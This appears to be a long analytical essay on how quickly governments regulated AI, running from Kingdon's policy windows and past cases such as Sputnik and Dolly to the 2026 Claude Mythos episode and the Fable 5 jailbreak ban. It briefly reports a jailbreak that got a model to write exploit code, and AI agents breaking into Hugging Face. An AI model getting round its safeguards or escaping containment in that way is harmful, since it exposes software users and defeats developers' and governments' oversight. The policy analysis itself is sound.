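In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon proposed a theory of why governments suddenly act on some problems and ignore others. He described three streams that mostly run separately. In one, people notice and define problems. In another, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, public mood and who holds office. A "policy window" opens when the three come together, and people who have been promoting a proposal can then present it as a solution to a current problem. The window closes when attention moves on, officials believe they have dealt with the problem, or different politicians take office.

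The AI Act fits this account well. ChatGPT posed a problem that everyone could see. The Future of Life Institute and others had argued since 2021 that the bill should cover general-purpose AI, and the Council had a text. The European elections of June 2024 gave negotiators a deadline. In Washington, the problem was just as visible and both parties were willing to talk, but senators had not agreed on a proposal when interest peaked.

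The theory also explains well why timing matters after adoption. Biden's window closed with the November 2024 election, when the Commerce Department's reporting rule was still a draft.

A weakness of Kingdon's account is that almost any outcome can be made to fit it afterwards. A law's passage can be put down to an open window, and its failure to a missing stream. The account does make one testable prediction, that people with a finished proposal should do better than people who start writing after the surprise. The EU and Chinese cases support this. The case of Congress doesn't, because members had plenty of bills ready and their leaders chose not to use them.

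Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, trace the pacing problem to the writer Larry Downes, who described it in 2009. They connect it to the older Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, officials can shape it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it, and it is hard to change.

The pacing problem is that laws take a long time to pass and also go out of date once passed. Reuel and Undheim worry more about laws going out of date, because legislators tend to write a law and leave it unchanged for five or ten years. The record of 2023 only partly supports the claim that laws are slow to pass. Regulators acted quickly under existing laws, and even the EU took just 235 days to go from its first proposals on generative AI to a deal. Legislators then deliberately added a two-year wait,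 which a general theory about slow law and fast technology doesn't explain.

### Sputnik and Dolly

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Like ChatGPT, it surprised the public more than the specialists, since the Soviet government had announced in 1955 that it planned to launch a satellite. A Senate subcommittee under Lyndon Johnson opened hearings 52 days after the launch. President Dwight Eisenhower asked Congress for a civilian space agency after 180 days and signed the law creating NASA after 298. NASA opened on 1 October 1958, 362 days after the launch.

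If the Senate hearings count as the first step, the three lags were 52, 246 and 64 days. American officials at the time recognized the problem in half the time Congress needed after ChatGPT, but Eisenhower and Congress took longer to decide on NASA than Biden's staff took on the executive order. The striking difference is that the Congress of 1958 passed a major law at all, with Democrats controlling both chambers and a Republican in the White House.

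Several things made it easier to create NASA. It absorbed an aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees and three large laboratories. Creating it took public money but didn't require any company to stop doing anything. Members of both parties also believed that the United States was losing a contest with the Soviet Union. In 2023, fear of losing to a rival instead discouraged regulation, because many American politicians thought that rules for AI companies would help China.

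Among the responses to ChatGPT, Britain's AI institute is the closest parallel to NASA because it was also a new public body with technical staff. It reported its first tests of unreleased models about 430 days after ChatGPT's release, 68 days longer than NASA took to open after Sputnik. Britain's time looks better given that it had no equivalent of the aeronautics agency NASA was built on, though its institute was also far smaller.

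The US government responded much faster to Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dolly was born in Scotland in July 1996, but the public learned of it only on 23 February 1997. The next day, President Bill Clinton asked a bioethics commission for advice. On 4 March, nine days after the news, he barred federal funding for cloning human beings.

Clinton could act that fast because the ban covered only what the federal government paid for. Congress had already restricted federal funding for research on human embryos, so the directive closed a gap in an existing policy. Clinton could only ask privately funded laboratories to hold back. Banning their work required a statute, and Congress never passed one. The House approved bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not.

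The American government had shown the same pattern in its response to human cloning, which began in 1997: the president acted within days where he controlled the money and made requests where he did not, while Congress debated for years. Cloning was an easier case in one respect, because hardly anyone was selling it. A ban on federal funding for large language models would have cost OpenAI little, since its money came from private investors.

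Both examples also make past regulation look quick, since many technologies spread for much longer before anyone regulated them. The United States passed its first federal law on aviation safety in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and only after the industry itself had asked for one.

### The lag measured against AI progress

A year's delay matters more if the technology changes a great deal in that year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, estimate that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The growth during a delay is then:

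*growth = 2^(days ÷ 110)*

The length of tasks AI models can handle doubles about three times in 334 days, the time between ChatGPT's release and Biden's executive order. If that rate holds, a government that takes as long to respond will be regulating models that can handle tasks roughly eight times as long as the models that caused the alarm could. The faster American response to Claude Mythos in 2026 took 56 days, enough time for half a doubling, or a rise of about 1.4 times.

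The calculation applies the pace of 2026 to any period, including 2023, when progress was slower on average. In earlier work at METR, Kwa and colleagues found that task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. At that rate, it would have grown only threefold in 334 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also finds a clear speed-up on several measures, apparently starting with the "reasoning" models of 2024.

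It also assumes that progress is smooth, which it was not in 2023. METR's first set of estimates put GPT-3.5 at 36 seconds and GPT-4 at five minutes. That rise is also eightfold, by coincidence, but it came in one step on day 104. METR's revised estimates put the GPT-4 versions of March 2023, November 2023 and April 2024 at four, four and three minutes. On this measure, a rule that took effect in the summer of 2023 would have applied to models about as capable as those available the following spring.

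The EU's long implementation lag mattered more. By 2 August 2025, when its duties for general-purpose models applied, the best model in METR's first set of estimates could handle tasks of an hour and 49 minutes, about 180 times as long as those GPT-3.5 could handle. Most of that growth came after the December 2023 deal, while the EU was finishing the text and then waiting for the first grace period to end.

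The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend to account for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. An error of that size would put the rise in task length over 334 days between seven and ten times. The task lengths for individual models were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects all models equally cancels out when one length is divided by another. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

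An eightfold rise is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. An eightfold rise from a few minutes, where models stood in 2023, represents less progress than one from several hours.

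METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. One forecast implied that the best models of September 2026 could complete tasks of almost 27 hours with 80 percent reliability, while the companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

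Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's numbers as a measure of everything AI can do. McGuire does roughly that when he converts a doubling time of about four months into models "250 times more capable" by the 2028 election. But governments have to worry about the tasks on which AI is improving fastest, and breaking into computers is a software task that often has a clear test of success.

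How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on both what it regulates and how fast AI improves. OpenAI's duty to publish a privacy notice in Italy would make just as much sense for a model that can work alone for a week. For such a model, a requirement for outside testing would need new tests, and a compute threshold would have to be changed.

### Were governments too slow?

Many observers think governments were dangerously slow. The Times concluded that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, told the paper, "There are no adults in this room." Rosman (2026) makes a similar argument about South Africa in *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* and calls for an independent capacity to evaluate AI before the disruption arrives.

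In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026), a former US ambassador to the OECD, quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, as warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. If that estimate is even roughly right, a lag of 334 days is far too long, and one of 1,341 days is much worse. Most of the people who wrote rules in 2023 were not planning for anything so urgent, and their grace periods made sense for a technology that companies would adopt gradually.

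This side's best evidence is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine companies or inspect their models. If the EU had set a grace period of one year instead of two, the Commission could have spent the year before the break-in asking OpenAI how it contained its agents.

An earlier start might not have let the Commission prevent the break-in, however, because the Act's research exemption may cover such tests. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a government was too slow or wrote the wrong rule, but acting faster only fixes the first problem.

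A similar point supports the case for delay. Reuel and Undheim observe that the EU could cover foundation models only because negotiations were still open when those models took off, and that a finished Act might have been largely useless for regulating them. The drafts support this more strongly than their paper suggests. The draft under discussion in early 2022 was Slovenia's, which would have exempted OpenAI from every requirement. If the EU had adopted it then, legislators would have had to reopen a law that companies were already complying with.

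China's April 2023 draft rules required chatbots to be accurate, which no company could guarantee, and regulators corrected this after a month of public comment. A fast measure can be fairly safe if it is narrow, temporary and easy to lift, as Italy's order was. OpenAI's service returned there after four weeks, so Italian users who had done nothing wrong were harmed only during that time.

These examples justify the time officials spent learning what to write, but they do much less to justify the time after December 2023. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts in mid-2024 and found broad agreement that enforcement and practical implementation would do more to keep AI rules relevant than the rules' scope or technical detail. The panel included few people from industry, but the finding fits what happened. The EU had more than two and a half years between the deal and the first possible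 fine, and it entered August 2026 with a model evaluation unit of about 40 people. Companies benefited fully from the grace periods, but the AI Office used them less well.

Reuel and Undheim recommend that governments set binding minimum standards early and revise them often. They accept that this has risks, including uncertainty for companies and more chances for industry to influence each revision. The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, so they are wrong that the Act has no way to update it. The Act is somewhat closer to what they recommend than they acknowledge.

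To shorten the delay after a law passes, Kornbluh wants Congress to give regulators firm deadlines and to write default rules that take effect automatically if a regulator misses them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. It set dates after which nobody could bury untreated waste unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards by then. Companies that would normally have benefited from delay now had a reason to want the agency to finish.

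A default of this kind might have saved the American reporting rule, which was still a draft when the order behind it was revoked. But Biden could not have created one that would outlast his presidency, because that required a statute from Congress. Europe's experience suggests that an automatic rule also works only if legislators are prepared to let it take effect. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses had a fixed starting date of August 2026, but the Commission proposed to move it when the technical standards were not ready.

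## The faster reaction to Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find security flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. American officials discussed it with the heads of the largest banks the same day. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI 56 days after the announcement, and ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. After ChatGPT's release, the United States took 334 days to issue an executive order and 425 to adopt its first binding measure.

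The response to Mythos is therefore a test of whether the delays of 2023 were typical. Day numbers for 2026 count from 7 April, and those for 2022 to 2024 still count from ChatGPT's release.

### Officials who already knew

On 26 March, journalists found drafts of a blog post about Mythos that Anthropic had left in a publicly accessible database. That month the company also privately warned government officials about what the model could do. Before the announcement, it had discussed with officials how the model could be used in both attack and defense, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

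Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. It gave access to more than 40 companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software before other developers caught up. Some outside researchers doubted that the model was such a leap, and in one test, much smaller open models also spotted one of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. But two weeks later Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that it had used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities.

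Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met with bank CEOs on day 0, Tuesday 7 April. Bloomberg and a law firm memo, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), both give that date. The news came out two days later. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters story whose sources spoke on the Thursday, places the meeting only in "this week", which can give the impression that Bessent and Powell took several days to call in the banks.

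Bessent could bring the bank chiefs to the Treasury at short notice partly because many of them happened to be in Washington already for a meeting of their lobby group. Otherwise he might have needed a few more days or a conference call.

The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on day 3, and finance officials in India and Japan had held similar meetings by day 17. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated computer network, where it outperformed every other model in the comparison. The White House met Anthropic in mid-April, around day 10, although the two were in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence at the US bank meeting as a sign that officials were worried about the financial system and not just continuing the dispute with Anthropic.

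On 5 May (day 28), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI already had arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, 32 House members from both parties wrote to the national cyber director asking for federal cybersecurity policy to be re-examined.

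### The order of 2 June

The White House had planned for Trump to sign an order at a ceremony on 21 May (day 44) but postponed it over concerns about American competitiveness. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, another law firm's summary, reports that the first version would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model. Trump signed the final version, which reduced the limit to 30 days, on 2 June (day 56) without a ceremony.

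Officials had publicly discussed much stricter ideas. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove that a model was safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with new drugs. Both the May draft and the final order ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes how the voluntary review should work. Agencies develop a secret set of tests for a model's hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners"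 get the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The review period of up to 30 days ends when the trusted partners get access, so the public might wait longer. Many summaries instead describe it as a review of up to 30 days before public release. The order does not oblige developers to take part.

Most of the other instructions concern the government's own computers. The order also told agencies to set up, within 30 days, a clearinghouse where companies and officials would check newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. It contains nine instructions, compared with about 150 in Biden's order.

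The order was the first time Trump himself had formally backed testing advanced models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with such testing, but that overlooks CAISI's agreements of four weeks earlier. The White House played down the order's scope. In a social media post quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, it insisted that it was not overseeing all new models and called such oversight government overreach.

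### Fable 5 comes and goes

On 9 June (day 63), Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, with safeguards that blocked requests related to hacking, including many harmless ones. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners only. The framework for reviewing such models was not due for another 53 days, but a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection. American and British officials had also helped test the safeguards in the preceding weeks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

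Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the problem with White House officials on a previously scheduled call. Amazon gave officials its report that night. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

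Officials spent hours on Friday, 12 June (day 66), trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. At 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, from using either model.

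Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., three days after its launch and roughly a day after Amazon's report reached the government.

Government officials told Politico that export controls had been a last resort after hours of pleading, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and could have avoided the directive by pausing access itself.

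A second motive was officials' suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Officials had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access, according to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). This motive fits the directive better than the jailbreak does, because a ban on foreign users would keep out a Chinese group that identified itself honestly but would not stop an American criminal from using the same jailbreak.

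On 26 June (day 80), Commerce allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July (day 85) after a 19-day absence.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the terms publicly. Anthropic would look for security risks in its models and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. The article concludes that Commerce strong-armed the company. Anthropic presented its promises as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, but it made them while Lutnick controlled whether it could sell its best model, so calling them "voluntary" overstates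 how free it was to refuse.

### Using an AI model as an export

Commerce relied on its power over exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Under rules based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a certain kind of transaction now requires a license. It does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments first. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, but it had never sent one covering every foreign national in the world.

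The directive applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with applying this to a chatbot. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied its order to citizens of every other country as well. Commerce also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

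The bigger difficulty is that answering questions with a model may not count as "releasing" it. Fable's users get replies to their requests but never see the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the replies, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this. The essay replies that the rules already deal with a similar risk in ordinary software. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rule on deemed exports doesn't cover the version a computer runs. The analogy seems sound, though distilling a model may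 be much easier than reconstructing a program.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The legal question matters for the next case because Commerce could send another letter just as quickly. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export rules cover things that cross a border, whereas Anthropic's models stay on servers and customers abroad use them remotely.

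### No agreed measure of severity

Amazon, Anthropic and the government could all agree that a jailbreak existed. They had no agreed way of deciding how bad it was.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's technique got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight completed it. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day.

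If this is right, withdrawing Fable did not protect anyone from that technique. But most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it showed the report to. The government never published its own assessment, so outsiders could not compare it with that evidence.

Security researchers have long had a standard scale for ordinary software flaws. After the directive, Anthropic proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure. Officials could object that a bypass found within two days of release suggests more will be found, and that a score for one jailbreak wouldn't reflect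 this.

In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, a source said a shared scale might have prevented the ban. The article also notes that Trump had scrapped Biden's reporting requirement, which also covered jailbreak test results.

Keeping that duty would probably not have been enough. The government had taken part in testing Fable and knew the release date. But officials had no rule in place on 12 June for which test results should stop a release and who should decide, and Biden's order did not contain one either. Anthropic also wanted such a rule, and wrote on the night of the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

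Anthropic trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to get Fable back on sale. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did judge the old safeguards that strong, the case for the ban looks weaker.

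### The parts that stayed slow

On 10 June (day 64), Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology leaders at federal agencies still had no clear direction from the White House on getting Mythos or using it on their networks. The Federal Reserve reportedly had no access for at least three months, even though its chair had helped warn the banks on day 0. Several of those banks were testing Mythos by then.

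Repairs were slower still. By September, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, software makers had fixed less than 1 percent of the flaws found with Mythos. People had to confirm each flaw and write most of the fixes, and an early warning does not shorten that work much.

The framework for voluntary reviews was due on 1 August (day 116). A White House official told Semafor that the administration had finished it on time (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a meeting on 4 August, where they reviewed what Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) described as a draft. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

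The public still can't read the framework. Trump's order makes the tests secret, and officials share the threshold only with selected developers and researchers. There is a reasonable case for this secrecy, since a published hacking test would be easier to prepare for and might give attackers ideas. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order does not classify the framework itself. A small AI company that was not part of the discussions has to decide whether to join the process without having read the framework.

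It is also unclear how voluntary the process is in practice. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), by two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, says the administration also held back the public release of OpenAI's latest model that month. When OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 widely, the White House insisted that it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision.

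CAISI, which has the most AI specialists of any civilian agency, had an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI action plan.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models already covered Mythos, as Just Security pointed out in the spring, but the Commission could not demand information or impose fines until 2 August (day 117). The US Congress still had not passed a general AI law by December.

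### How much faster was it?

| Step | After ChatGPT | After Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Financial authorities warn the banks | No counterpart | Day 0 |
| White House meets the developer | Day 155 | About day 10 |
| First collective step in Congress | Day 98, hearings | Day 36, letter from 32 House members |
| President signs an order | Day 334 | Day 56 |
| Companies agree to voluntary terms | Day 233 | Day 119 |
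| First binding federal measure on AI developers | Day 425 | Day 66 |
| Congress passes a general AI law | Not by day 1,466 | Not by day 242 |

Trump's order came 278 days sooner than Biden's, measured from the surprise that preceded each. About half of that difference came from starting earlier, as the White House met the developer 145 days sooner. It then took 46 days to produce an order, compared with 179 for Biden's staff. Counting from the leak on 26 March instead would add 12 days to the 2026 response times, which changes little.

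The two orders are not equivalent, though. Biden's covered subjects from housing to bioweapons and led to a legal duty for developers, while Trump's mostly covered cybersecurity and bound no company. The voluntary terms are a fairer comparison, because in both years the government negotiated promises with a handful of large companies. By that comparison, the response to Mythos was only about twice as fast.

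Italy's order against ChatGPT is the closest counterpart to the directive of 12 June. In both cases an agency used an older law against one company, acted within days of a reported fault, and demanded less than the company ended up doing. OpenAI blocked everyone in Italy, and Anthropic withdrew its models worldwide. Both services came back within a month, after the companies made changes. But the Italian authority published its reasons and a list of conditions with dates, so OpenAI knew what it had to do. Anthropic received a letter that gave no specific details of the security concern, and learned from conversations what might satisfy officials.

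### Why the second response was quicker

Anthropic's warnings in March explain the same-day bank meeting well, because Bessent and Powell could not have understood a new model and gathered the bank chiefs in an afternoon if they had first heard of it that morning. But a warning alone does not guarantee action. Sam Altman showed GPT-4 to members of Congress weeks before its release in 2023, and that did not lead to any measure.

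The kind of harm probably mattered more. People worried about ChatGPT's effects on jobs, schools, elections, privacy and human survival, and no department was responsible for all of these. Mythos raised one urgent problem, cyberattacks, and the officials responsible for it were easy to identify. Bank regulators, for example, already made banks prepare for such attacks. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the model turned AI risk "from theory to reality" for many people. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a critic of AI regulation, accepted that these cyber risks were more real than most.

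Companies with early access could also start finding and fixing software flaws at once, and officials could encourage this without first settling how to regulate AI. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think this made Mythos a fairly easy case, since vaccines and protective equipment against a biological threat would take far longer to prepare than a software fix.

The institutes founded after 2023 also helped, though less at the start than one might expect. Britain had experienced testers ready, which it had lacked in the spring of 2023. CAISI could check Anthropic's new safeguards, which must have made it easier for Lutnick to lift the controls after 18 days. But the June ban began with a call from Amazon, and officials imposed it within about a day, acting mainly on what the company's chief executive told them even though they had a testing institute.

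The legal tool let Commerce act overnight once it had decided to, but Commerce had the same power in 2023. In May 2025 it had even withdrawn Biden's planned export rule for AI models. The government acted faster in 2026 because officials now saw a threat serious enough to try an uncertain legal argument, and one Cabinet secretary could sign the letter.

Anthropic's caution gave officials time to write an order before they had to deal with a widely used product. OpenAI had released ChatGPT to a mass audience before most governments took a first step. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months, and Hassett cited this in April as part of the response. When Anthropic did release a public version, the administration went from a voluntary policy to a ban in ten days, then dropped the ban 18 days later.

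### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 (day 242), Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they wrote that they had told the US government before the public. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

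On 2 December, the NSA had already urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record reported this in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), along with a statement from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed. The British agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. Neither the agency nor the companies saw an immediate threat to the public.

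The recognition lag was minus three days, counted from the public announcement. Officials must have taken some time to respond after the companies told them, but the date they were told is not public. If developers regularly brief governments before announcing publicly, the announcement date will become a poor starting point for measuring how fast officials react.

The circumstances favored a fast response. The replacement standards already existed, and the companies did not expect the findings to weaken those standards, so the NSA could speed up an existing plan instead of writing a new one. It also did not have to restrict anyone's product. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have known about the problem longer than anyone, still do not expect to finish their own move to the new standards until the first half of 2027.

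The early notice depended on the companies' goodwill. Trump's June order invites developers to submit models for review, but does not require them to report what an unreleased model discovers. The companies also kept the details secret, which made it hard for outsiders to judge the danger. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard used in online finance, but Bitcoin's price still fell sharply.
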